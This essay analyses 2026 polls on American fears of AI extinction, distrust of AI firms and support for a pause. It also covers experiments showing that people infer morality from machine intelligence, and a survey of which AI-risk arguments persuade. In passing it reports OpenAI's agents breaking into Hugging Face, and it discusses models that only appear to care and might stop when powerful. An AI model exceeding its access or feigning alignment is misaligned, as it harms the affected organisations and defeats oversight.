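Americans have a much lower opinion of AI's present abilities than of its future ones. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), they still rate AI as worse than people at every task included in both the 2023 and 2026 polls, such as driving a car, giving medical advice and recommending whom to hire. The share who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven points, mostly because more people now think it drives about as well. The share who think AI does better than people rose only for helping students with homework, from 26 to 29 per cent.

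Those tasks don't include programming or mathematics, where AI companies report some of their most striking results. Most people already thought in 2023 that AI would one day be smarter than humans, so a speaker may be more likely to tell them something new by describing what AI can do in those two fields.

Expecting smarter machines does not seem to worry people much by itself. In a Rethink Priorities survey, worry correlated most strongly with expecting AI to do more harm than good, less strongly with expecting extinction, and least with expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass people, yet more of them wanted to pause its development. These correlations come from one survey and cannot show how people would react to hearing a claim about AI capabilities. They fit the objection that a more powerful AI will be more useful, since 48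 per cent of Americans at the time expected AI to do more good than harm and 31 per cent expected more harm.

### How many people expect a catastrophe

By September 2026, far more people were telling pollsters that AI might end humanity. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, and about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post on 9–13 October, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

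| Poll | Date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | How likely AI is to cause human extinction within 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more |
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
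| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, in ABC News | 9–13 October 2026 | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

The three recent results are closer than they look. Adding Politico's top two answers gives 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent who told Ipsos that the risk was high. The 73 per cent includes people who were "somewhat" concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, an answer that even Garfinkel, who put the risk at 1 per cent or less, could have given.

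The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. In 2023 Rethink Priorities criticised a YouGov question that asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race. Some people might answer based on how likely they thought this was, others on how bad it would be, and others on how anxious they felt.

That YouGov question is still a useful baseline because Quinnipiac's resembles it. In 2023, 18 per cent were very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned. By September 2026, both shares were higher, and the "very concerned" share had more than doubled. The pollsters and the wording differ, but a change this large probably reflects some real increase in concern.

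Comparing the Politico poll with Rethink Priorities' 22 per cent would exaggerate the increase, because Rethink Priorities set a limit of 50 years, while Politico's question, as reported, had no deadline. In 2023, 44 per cent of respondents to another YouGov question without a deadline already thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction.

Even in October 2026, extinction came last among the AI risks listed in an ABC News poll. In that poll, 73 per cent of adults saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 per cent that economic inequality would grow. A third saw a high risk of extinction. That is still a large audience, but advocates who start with extinction are choosing the listed risk that the fewest people rate as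 high.

### People using AI, or AI itself

The most useful result for deciding how outreach should begin comes from a Quinnipiac University poll, which asked Americans whether they were more concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or about autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about humans using AI, and 33 per cent about AI agents. Another 12 per cent gave no opinion, and 2 per cent volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

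Fear for human survival is a poor guide to whether someone accepts the goals premise, that some AI systems will pursue unintended goals. If 73 per cent of American adults fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival and 52 per cent mainly fear human misuse of AI, at least 25 per cent must hold both fears. The 33 per cent who mainly fear AI agents can make up at most 45 per cent of those who fear for human survival.

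The 52 per cent have not rejected the goals premise, however. Quinnipiac made people choose, and someone can think misuse more likely while taking both dangers seriously. People could express both fears in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people misusing the models. So a majority already accepts that AI might do harm without anyone telling it to.

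An autonomous agent could cause harm without having a wrong goal. It could misunderstand an order, break down, or carry out a criminal's instructions with nobody watching. A person who fears such harm may still think of AI as an unreliable tool. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5 per cent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because unintended outcomes include pollution from data centres, which requires no machine with goals of its own.

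Quinnipiac's question is even less of a test of the orthogonality thesis, because people could give either answer whether or not they accept the thesis. Someone among the 52 per cent might accept it, agreeing that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal, but fear dictators more because they expect dictators to do their damage first. Someone among the 33 per cent might fear autonomous agents because they think the agents are stupid, and reject the thesis because they expect a truly intelligent agent to be kind. To test the thesis, a pollster would have to ask whether a machine much more intelligent than any person could still have a pointless or cruel goal.

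One result does suggest that few people expect today's AI to be morally good. Weimer (2026) reported in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* that three-quarters of Americans think AI is incapable of making ethical decisions. But respondents might mean that AI does not know right from wrong (moral competence) or that it does not care (moral motivation). People who say this about today's chatbots may also expect better of a superintelligence.

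So about half of Americans have the same first thought as the father on LessWrong, who took his son's explanation of AI risk as a warning about misuse. A speaker who begins with capabilities should expect this reaction. The orthogonality thesis may not be the right answer to it, because many people who fear misuse may doubt that a program can want anything.

### Trust in the people who would have to stop it

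People seem more ready to accept that developers may fail to correct a fault in time, a part of the argument that advocates debate less. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, and 73 per cent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

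A person can distrust AI companies and still expect the government, or another company, to shut down a dangerous system. But speakers will rarely have to argue at length that companies might miss or ignore a serious fault.

The same distrust can make people doubt warnings from the companies themselves. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say. Another 26 per cent thought such warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune. This group may also take a company's statements about how powerful its AI has become as advertising.

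### Support for slowing down

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). People who hold this view may still expect control to be easy.

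Support for particular measures depends on the choices that pollsters offer:

- Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. Some 55 per cent said good and 13 per cent said bad, according to The Straits Times, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.
- Politico offered a pause, on the grounds that AI is already "good enough", or continued development for the sake of large benefits. A pause got 48 per cent and continued development 31 per cent. Another 22 per cent did not know, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported.
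- The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options. Some 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

A pause looks most popular when respondents don't have to choose between it and something milder. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its developers could prove it safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares total well over 100 per cent, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. They probably wanted more caution but had not settled on a policy. Quinnipiac's result suggests that many of them would choose slowing down if they had to pick, and CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development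 but not stop it.

Support for a pause on some AI research also varies with the wording of the question. In 2023 YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent support across different wordings. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had called for a pause and that others disagreed, and found 51 per cent support, with supporters still outnumbering opponents by two to one.

None of these questions involved a personal sacrifice for the respondent. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but the companies would bear most of the burden of a slowdown. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73 per cent chose safety, but hardly anyone opposes responsible development in general. A harder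 question would include a personal loss, such as higher bills, a worse pension or no longer having a chatbot the respondent uses at work.

The Politico figures show that fear of AI and support for a pause are only loosely connected. Of the adults polled, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 48 per cent chose a pause. At least 15 per cent therefore saw such a risk without choosing a pause. They may have thought that a pause would fail or that a rival country would take the lead, or they may have given the first answer without much thought.

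### Stated risk and everyday worry

People can tell a pollster that a danger is serious but rarely think about it. Rethink Priorities tried to measure this by asking how much people worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. Some 72 per cent worried a little or not at all, and 28 per cent worried at least a fair amount, including less than 10 per cent who worried a lot or more. More people, 46 per cent, had told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, even though the Rethink Priorities question covered every kind of harm, from lost jobs to extinction.

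Everyday worry has probably grown since then, but later polls measure how worried people are about AI rather than how often they think about it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026. Fox News found that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about it.

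People also expect AI to be worse for others than for themselves. In October 57 per cent told the ABC pollsters that AI was bad for society, and 49 per cent that it was bad for them personally. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a larger gap. In June and July, 58 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. In an earlier round, in February and March, about 41 per cent of those who were working worried about losing their own job or hours. The figure for the whole sample was 29 per cent, but 30 per cent of that sample were not working.

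Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota quoted by the Los Angeles Times, had both kinds of fear. He worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he could picture running up and down the motorway day and night, and this worry affected his plans. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, but said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

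Some poll answers are also less firm than they look. Annenberg asked the same 1,241 people about AI's effect on the country in both rounds, and the correlation between their answers was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second. People had real opinions, but many shifted within a few months. Annenberg did not test views on extinction this way, and most people have had less occasion to think about that subject. Answers may also depend on what kind of AI people picture. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in February for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction.

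### Polling in a month of AI news

The September polls came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, and while AI laboratory staff were publicly warning that AI could kill everyone. The Straits Times reported that 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Respondents may have been thinking of any of these stories, or of the fight over data centres before the midterm elections. Polls of this kind cannot separate the stories' effects, so the results cannot show whether claims about AI's power or about its goals frightened people more.

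Much of the unease also predated the news. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent already held that view in February, almost the same share as in the later AP-NORC poll. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 per cent more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50 per cent a year earlier. In September, 53 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, barely changed from March.

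In polls by Reuters and Ipsos, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August sample was about as large, the margin on the difference between the two polls is about four points, so chance alone could explain the rise.

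## Experiments on whether people expect smarter machines to be more moral

Experiments can test whether people assume that a more intelligent machine will also behave better, though polls don't show how many people do. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine such experiments with British adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research.

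Myers and Everett submitted the paper in December 2025 to the journal *Experimental Philosophy*, which published it on 2 June 2026. They report 3,895 participants in total, but the sample sizes they list add up to 3,913. They describe all nine experiments as preregistered, meaning they recorded their predictions and planned analyses in advance, which left less room to pick flattering results. However, in their supplement they name Study 1a as an exception, while also linking to a preregistration for it.

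### OmegaAI and Tom

Four pilot studies, labelled A to D, were about AI alone. The five main studies compared a hypothetical AI, OmegaAI, with a hypothetical man, Tom.

In Study 1a, each of the 695 participants read one short description of either OmegaAI or Tom, described as having either extremely high or very low intelligence. In the high-intelligence description of OmegaAI, experts had given it many different tests, its intelligence was extremely high on all of them, and independent testers agreed. The descriptions of Tom replaced the testers with his friends and acquaintances. Intelligence here meant reasoning, understanding the world, acquiring knowledge and solving problems, and the descriptions contained nothing about good behaviour. The text asked participants to suppose that the assessments were correct. They then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected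 OmegaAI or Tom to be, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

A weakness of this design is that people who read about a clever AI and people who read about a stupid one may picture different machines from different makers. Study 1b avoided this by asking 739 people to each rate one agent twice, with only its intelligence changed between ratings. They first rated the agent after reading that it had very low intelligence, then rated it again after reading about a breakthrough. For OmegaAI, the breakthrough was an advance in machine learning. For Tom, it was a pill that soon made him "intelligent at a super-human level".

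In both studies, other groups read about high or low morality instead, so that Myers and Everett could check whether people infer intelligence from morality.

### Smarter and more moral

Participants thought OmegaAI was more moral when the text described it as intelligent. In Study 1a, its average morality rating was 2.55 when the text described its intelligence as very low and 3.49 when the text described it as extremely high. Dividing this difference by the typical spread of the answers gives a Cohen's d of 0.76, just below the 0.8 conventionally considered large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of the high-intelligence text would give a higher morality rating than a random reader of the low-intelligence text about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten if the text made no difference.

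Participants also rated Tom as more moral when his intelligence was high (4.85) than when it was low (4.25; d = 0.64). When intelligence rose suddenly in Study 1b, OmegaAI's morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54 (d = 0.78), while Tom's rose only from 3.99 to 4.22 (d = 0.17).

Participants expected intelligence to improve a machine's morals, but they did not expect a highly intelligent machine to be especially good. A rating of about 3.5 is still below the middle of the scale, and when Myers and Everett asked for a comparison with an average person, participants in both studies rated even the highly intelligent OmegaAI as less moral.

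People also inferred intelligence from morality. In Study 1a, they thought a moral OmegaAI was more intelligent than an immoral one, and a moral Tom much more intelligent than an immoral Tom. This suggests a halo effect, in which one good quality leads people to see the others more favourably. Myers and Everett doubt that a halo effect explains everything, because the influence was uneven. In Study 1b, for example, raising an agent's morality changed its perceived intelligence more than raising its intelligence changed its perceived morality. But a halo effect may itself be uneven, so it could still be part of the explanation. The danger ratings are stronger evidence against it, because a purely favourable impression should make OmegaAI seem safer, and in most of the experiments it did not.

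### Knowing what is right and caring about it

People can reasonably expect a smarter AI to have more moral competence, but expecting it to have more moral motivation is a much stronger assumption. A single question about how "moral" OmegaAI is cannot show which of the two people expect.

Studies 2a and 2b therefore measured moral competence and moral motivation directly. For competence, participants rated how much the agent knew about moral norms, how well it could predict good and bad outcomes, and how well it could explain why an action was right or wrong. For motivation, they rated how concerned it was to avoid harm, how motivated it was to help others, and how fair it was.

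Myers and Everett also defined intelligence more narrowly, in a way close to Bostrom's definition. They told participants to think only of the agent's "ability to achieve whatever goal" it was working towards. An AI that makes paperclips extremely well would count as highly intelligent on this definition, so the description gave participants no reason to expect kindness.

Participants expected a more intelligent machine to be more moral. In Study 2a, which compared high with low intelligence, they rated the high-intelligence OmegaAI 1.93 points higher on moral competence (d = 1.55) and 1.26 points higher on moral motivation (d = 0.89). In Study 2b, which described a sudden breakthrough, OmegaAI's rating for moral motivation rose from 2.76 to 4.51 (d = 1.07), while Tom's rose from 3.94 to 4.78 (d = 0.56).

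When the same people give both ratings, d is the average change divided by the spread of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1.07 would mean that about 86 per cent of participants raised their rating of OmegaAI, and a d of 0.56 would mean that about 71 per cent raised their rating of Tom. OmegaAI started much lower than Tom, and despite the larger effect, people still rated it slightly less kind than him after the breakthrough.

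In Study 3, 365 participants read about the breakthrough and were then asked directly how it had affected each quality. They answered on a slider from −50 ("drastically reduced") through 0 (no change) to 50 ("drastically increased"). For OmegaAI, the average was 19.5 for moral competence and 14.2 for moral motivation. The effect on motivation is large by the usual standard (d = 0.92) because most participants moved the slider in the same direction, but on average they moved it less than a third of the way to "drastically increased". The result for Tom was almost the same (d = 0.89). People who think intelligence improves character therefore seem to say so when asked, so the earlier ratings are less likely to have been careless mistakes.

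The questions leave some doubt about what participants took "motivation" to mean. The fairness question was partly about whether the agent was unbiased and impartial. Someone could rate a calculating machine as highly impartial because it has no friends or grudges, without thinking that it cares about anyone. Similarly, participants might have rated an AI as "motivated to help others" only because companies build AI assistants to help. The low ratings are ambiguous too. A barely working machine may have scored badly on concern for others because participants thought it incapable of concern.

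### Trust rose more consistently than danger

The table shows how ratings of AI differed when the AI was more intelligent. Differences are in points on the seven-point scale, except in Study 3, which used the slider from −50 to 50. The absolute value of d is in brackets. For Studies 2a, 2b and 3, the morality column gives ratings of moral motivation.

| Study | Less and more intelligent AI | Morality | Trust | Danger |
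|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts say AI will never match humans, or will surpass them | +0.63 (0.48) | +0.54 (0.40) | +1.03 (0.70) |
| Pilot B | AI fails to find a vaccine, or finds one | +0.93 (0.63) | +1.53 (1.13) | −0.32 (0.22) |
| Pilot C | AI like ChatGPT becomes superintelligent | +0.24 (0.22) | −0.18 (0.16) | +0.83 (0.80) |
| Pilot D | Basic AI agent becomes superintelligent | +0.44 (0.38) | +0.42 (0.37) | +0.89 (0.68) |
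| 1a | Very low or extremely high intelligence | +0.94 (0.76) | +1.59 (1.16) | +0.01 (0.00) |
| 1b | Very low intelligence rises suddenly | +1.11 (0.78) | +1.80 (1.02) | +0.02 (0.01) |
| 2a | Very bad or extremely good at reaching goals | +1.26 (0.89) | +1.97 (1.32) | −0.11 (0.08) |
| 2b | Very low skill at reaching goals rises suddenly | +1.75 (1.07) | +2.04 (1.05) | −0.37 (0.17) |
| 3 | As in 2b, but participants rate the change itself | +14.2 (0.92) | +18.1 (0.78) | +12.8 (0.46) |

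Myers and Everett write that trust rose in all their studies, but their supplement shows a slight fall in Pilot C. The danger results conflict more. Perceived danger clearly rose in Pilots A, C and D and in Study 3, did not reliably change in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a, and fell slightly in Pilot B and Study 2b. The evidence for the two falls is weak, with Bayes factors of about 1, which means the data fit a real change and no change about equally well. The more important question is why a smarter AI seemed more dangerous in four experiments but not reliably more dangerous in three others.

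Myers and Everett suggest that greater ability makes an AI more capable of causing harm, but that people also infer kindness from its intelligence, which makes harm seem less likely. In Study 3, participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation expected a smaller rise in danger. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't vary motivation separately in that study.

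The AI's starting intelligence may also matter. In Studies 1a to 2b it was very low, and participants already rated the AI fairly dangerous, between 4.4 and 4.7 out of 7, perhaps because they expected it to make bad mistakes. Making it smarter would then remove one danger but add another. The AI in Pilot C was comparable to ChatGPT and started at 4.1, so there would have been fewer mistakes to fix. This cannot explain Study 3, where danger ratings rose even though OmegaAI also began with very low intelligence. But that study asked people what the breakthrough would do, which may have led them to think about what a much more powerful machine could do.

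A similar point applies to trust. "Trustworthy" can mean that a machine is well-intentioned or just that it works. Four studies had before-and-after ratings of an AI whose intelligence rose, and the AI gained more trust in those where it had seemed less intelligent at the start:

- In Pilot C it began with an intelligence rating of 4.92, and trust fell by 0.18 points.
- In Pilot D it began at 2.93, and trust rose by 0.42.
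- In Study 1b it began at 2.35, and trust rose by 1.80.
- In Study 2b it began at 2.29, and trust rose by 2.04.

The wording also differed between these studies, so the pattern is only suggestive. But we would expect it if much of the extra trust was confidence that a very unreliable machine had become reliable.

Other work suggests that people don't trust an AI on moral questions just because it seems capable. An earlier paper by Everett and Myers found that people expect AI moral advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person for the greater good, and distrust advisers that are utilitarian. In the University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions is still some way off*, Everett said that trust in such advisers also depends on whether they match human values. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) reported the finding in their title, *People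 defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

### What a capability claim does on its own

Pilot A is the closest of the nine experiments to capability-first outreach. One group read that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human, perhaps sooner than people think. This text mentioned chess, mathematics and chatbots, but contained no warning or argument about goals. The other group read that AI could never become smart in the way people are.

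The readers who learned that AI would surpass humans rated it about one point more dangerous, but also about half a point more trustworthy and slightly more than half a point more moral. So a capability claim can raise both fear and trust. A listener may conclude that AI will be powerful and will probably use its power fairly well.

Fear rose about twice as much as trust, however, which is encouraging for advocates of starting with capabilities. Some of the difference may come from the sceptical text, since a reader who is told that chatbots only repeat words has less to fear than someone who reads nothing. Pilot C avoids that problem by comparing people's ratings before and after they read a single text. In that text, an AI comparable to ChatGPT, and so close to what the public already knows, becomes superintelligent. People then rated it considerably more dangerous, slightly less trustworthy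 and only a little more moral. For an audience that uses chatbots, these results better indicate the effect of a capability claim than the larger effects in Studies 1a to 2b, where the AI began as nearly useless.

Pilot B shows how the choice of example can undermine a warning about AI. In it, OmegaAI took minutes to design a promising vaccine that had taken scientists years. Readers trusted OmegaAI much more than an AI that had failed at the task, and thought it slightly less dangerous, if anything. Myers and Everett recognised that they had mixed intelligence with benefit, so they described intelligence in more general terms in the later studies. An advocate who uses a medical discovery to show how powerful AI is also mixes the two.

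### A reason to open with the thesis, and reasons not to

If people tend to assume that a smarter machine has better motives, that is a reason to begin with the orthogonality thesis, before impressive facts about AI can make them think better of its motives. Armstrong illustrated the thesis by asking how well a chess computer would have to play before it began to feed the hungry, a question Myers and Everett repeat.

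An analysis of Study 3 gives this strategy some support. Among participants who expected the same change in moral motivation, those who expected a larger rise in moral competence trusted the agent slightly less. Myers and Everett think these people pictured an agent that was learning more about morality without coming to care more about it. A speaker who got listeners to picture AI that way might also reduce their trust. The evidence is thin, because the effect was small and only just statistically significant. The analysis also compared people who already held different views, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone tried to change those views.

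The same tendency can also be a reason not to open with the orthogonality thesis. The blogger who wanted an argument's premises to be more plausible than its conclusion would probably advise against starting with a claim that contradicts what listeners already assume.

The orthogonality thesis may also rebut a belief that few people hold, since few participants seem to have thought that intelligence guarantees good values. They rated the intelligent OmegaAI as less moral than an average person in Studies 1a and 1b, and as having about the same moral motivation as an average person in Study 2a. They rated it slightly higher than an average person only in Study 2b. Someone can expect smarter machines to be more moral in general and still accept that a brilliant machine might have a terrible goal, just as someone can expect tall people to be better at basketball and still know a tall person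 who plays badly. Myers and Everett acknowledge that their results do not show that people reject the thesis in its strong form.

For many listeners, then, the useful correction may be more modest than the full orthogonality thesis. A speaker could say that an AI can know exactly what people consider wrong without caring about it. This addresses participants' boldest inference, from moral competence to moral motivation, without asking anyone to imagine all possible minds.

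### Whether people think cleverness makes humans ruthless

Some advocates expect ordinary people to believe the opposite of what Myers and Everett found. In an online discussion, one suspected that most people would sooner agree that smarter humans are more ruthless. This advocate thought the idea that minds are kind by default appeals mainly to people with unusually kind friends, and that the wider public would be suspicious of a plan to make AI much smarter and see whether it turns out nice. Another advocate, however, recalled about a dozen people asking, in one form or another, whether such a smart machine wouldn't realise that killing humans is wrong.

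The results for Tom are better evidence than either recollection. Greater intelligence raised his perceived morality in Studies 1a and 1b and his perceived moral motivation in Studies 2a, 2b and 3. It also made him seem more dangerous in four of those five studies, with effects between 0.20 and 0.47. In Study 1a, the averages in Myers and Everett's supplement show no reliable change in how dangerous he seemed, although the main text reports that intelligence made people fear him less. These results partly support the advocate who expected suspicion of clever people, since participants generally saw a more intelligent Tom as somewhat more dangerous but not as less moral.

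People's suspicion of superhuman intelligence may depend on where it comes from. Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman mental ability from brain technology with immorality. Myers and Everett suggest that altering a human seems impure or unnatural, and that this worry would not apply to a machine, which was artificial to begin with. Their own results fit this explanation only loosely. In Study 1b, Tom got his superhuman intelligence from a pill, and people still saw him as slightly more moral afterwards, though the increase was smaller than in Study 1a, where he was simply clever.

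### Models that behave better as they improve

One could argue that the participants are right. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that among released AI models, the more capable ones agree more closely with human moral judgements. Someone who has watched chatbots become both cleverer and more considerate has good grounds for expecting the next one to be better still. There is some support for the inference among humans too, since, as a participant in another online discussion pointed out, people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes and are less violent.

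Somebody answered that remark with an analogy to rockets. Large rockets blow up less often than small ones because their makers spend more on testing them, so nobody should build a rocket a hundred times bigger than any before it and trust it to be safe because of its size.

Myers and Everett make the same kind of reply about AI, attributing the good behaviour of present models mostly to deliberate safety work. Companies train models on human ratings of their answers, train them to follow written principles, and pay people to try to provoke bad behaviour before release. A capable model without this training, or with its effects removed, behaves worse. People who infer good morals from intelligence may therefore be roughly right for now, but for the wrong reason. They would be wrong if competition led companies to spend less on safety, or if someone released a powerful model with no safety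 training.

Myers and Everett add that the belief could undermine itself, because people who think AI becomes safer just by becoming smarter have less reason to demand the safety work that made it safer.

This is a strong reply to the claim that intelligence is enough, but it doesn't show that intelligence contributes nothing. Safety training may work better on a more capable model, because the model can understand what its trainers want and apply it to new cases. Myers and Everett partly accept this when they say that safety training builds on moral competence. They object more strongly to inferring that the model is motivated by real concern for human welfare. In their view, training on human ratings makes a model act as if it cares, and the engineering doesn't support crediting it with more than that. The distinction matters in practice if a system that only acts as if it cares would stop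 doing so when it became much more powerful, and studies of public opinion can't tell us whether it would.

The reply is useful in outreach. When a listener objects that each new chatbot is more polite than the last, the speaker can agree that this is a fair observation and then explain what companies had to do to make that happen. That leads to the question of whether companies will keep doing it.

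### How far the results apply

Everyone in these experiments lived in the United Kingdom and was paid to answer questions online. Their average age was between 41 and 45. They may differ from the Americans whom most AI risk campaigns address, and from people in countries where attitudes to machines are different. The journal received the paper in December 2025, so all the answers predate the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have changed what people expect of a capable AI.

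OmegaAI was hypothetical, and the text asked participants to take its intelligence for granted. People who hear a real claim about AI can doubt it, and they also have a particular product or company in mind, which may affect their views. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) had participants rate 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities, and concluded that AI should not be treated as a single category. Participants who credited an AI with more agency, roughly the ability to think and act, also tended to credit it with more moral agency. That resembles the inference from intelligence to morality, but it is only a correlation, and moral agency is the ability to act rightly or wrongly, so an evil machine could have it too.

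Myers and Everett asked participants how familiar they were with AI, and in some studies also gave them a short quiz. Familiarity and quiz scores had little relation to how moral participants thought a smarter AI would be. If that is right, general education about AI will not stop people from inferring that a smarter AI would be more moral, and an advocate who wants to correct that inference will have to address it directly. The quiz was too easy to settle the question, though, since most people in Study 2b got every answer right.

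In all nine experiments, a smarter AI seemed more moral to participants, but the same two researchers designed every experiment, with similar wording and the same recruitment website. The finding will probably hold up in similar samples. The size of the effect is much less certain, since it ranged from small in Pilot C to large in Study 2b.

The most important gap for outreach is that Myers and Everett never taught anyone the orthogonality thesis. Their results show that many people make an inference the thesis warns against, but not that hearing the thesis would stop them, let alone make them more concerned or more willing to support a law. A direct test would give some people a capability claim, some the thesis, some both in one order or the other, and some neither, then ask everyone about the AI's motives, its danger and what governments should do. Comparing the two orders would show whether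 the thesis helps more at the start of a conversation or later, after a listener has said that a smart enough machine would know better.

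## Tests of whether reading or hearing an argument changes people's minds

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed people arguments that AI is dangerous, whereas Myers and Everett only described imaginary machines. Grace and Young had written up several such arguments for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and wanted to know whether the public would find the same ones weak as they did. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace calls the survey small and scrappy and warns that it was not carefully checked for errors. It is still useful because it showed rival arguments to similar people and asked the same questions about each one.

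### One argument per person

About 570 Americans took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven texts, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Afterwards, they estimated the probability again.

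Ten of the texts were real arguments, and the eleventh was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, announcing an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but then argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

In the main round, 65 per cent of people gave the same probability after reading as before, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. Estimates rose by an average of about 1.3 percentage points across the ten real arguments. The arguments made little difference to people's views, which were already fairly pessimistic, with an average starting estimate of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent.

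The way people entered their answers seems to have mattered too. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some chose a button for a range such as 5–25 per cent. Slider users both raised and lowered their answers more often, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Button users gave much lower estimates from the start. Young suspected that buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1–5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable.

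Participants' ratings of how compelling they found the texts are even harder to interpret. All eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3. The text about music ranked third most compelling but third from last at raising estimates of the probability of catastrophe. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

Grace took the music result as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. But people may have been rating the text they were shown as an argument that AI will contribute to music, and it is a good argument for that. Either way, a campaign that picks the message people call most convincing may not pick the one that changes their beliefs.

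### Objections and expert opinion

In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates of the risk, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. If each of the 28 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split that uneven would occur in about one in 80 surveys. Estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, when Grace and Young removed the counterarguments.

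AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives examples of these counterarguments. One argument is that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals, because it will be like a species with superior abilities. A counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not seem to have dominated them. The list does not reply to the counterarguments. One reader of the survey suggested adding a reply to each, to see whether people had reacted to the counterarguments themselves or just to the fact that some existed.

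Grace and Young compared different rounds instead of randomly choosing who saw the counterarguments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the reversal suggests that the results of testing a message in a survey may not hold for news coverage. A text that raises concern when people read it alone may lower concern when it appears in an article beside a critic's reply.

The text about expert opinion did worst. This surprised Grace, since advocates constantly cite experts in public. The version in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* says that typical members of the relevant expert groups often put a substantial probability on human extinction or something similar, "e.g. 5%". Half of the participants had already given 11 per cent or more, so the text may have failed because some of them trusted the experts and lowered their estimates. Appeals to authority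 also failed with conservative focus groups, though, so the low figure may not fully explain the result.

### Which texts resemble the two openings

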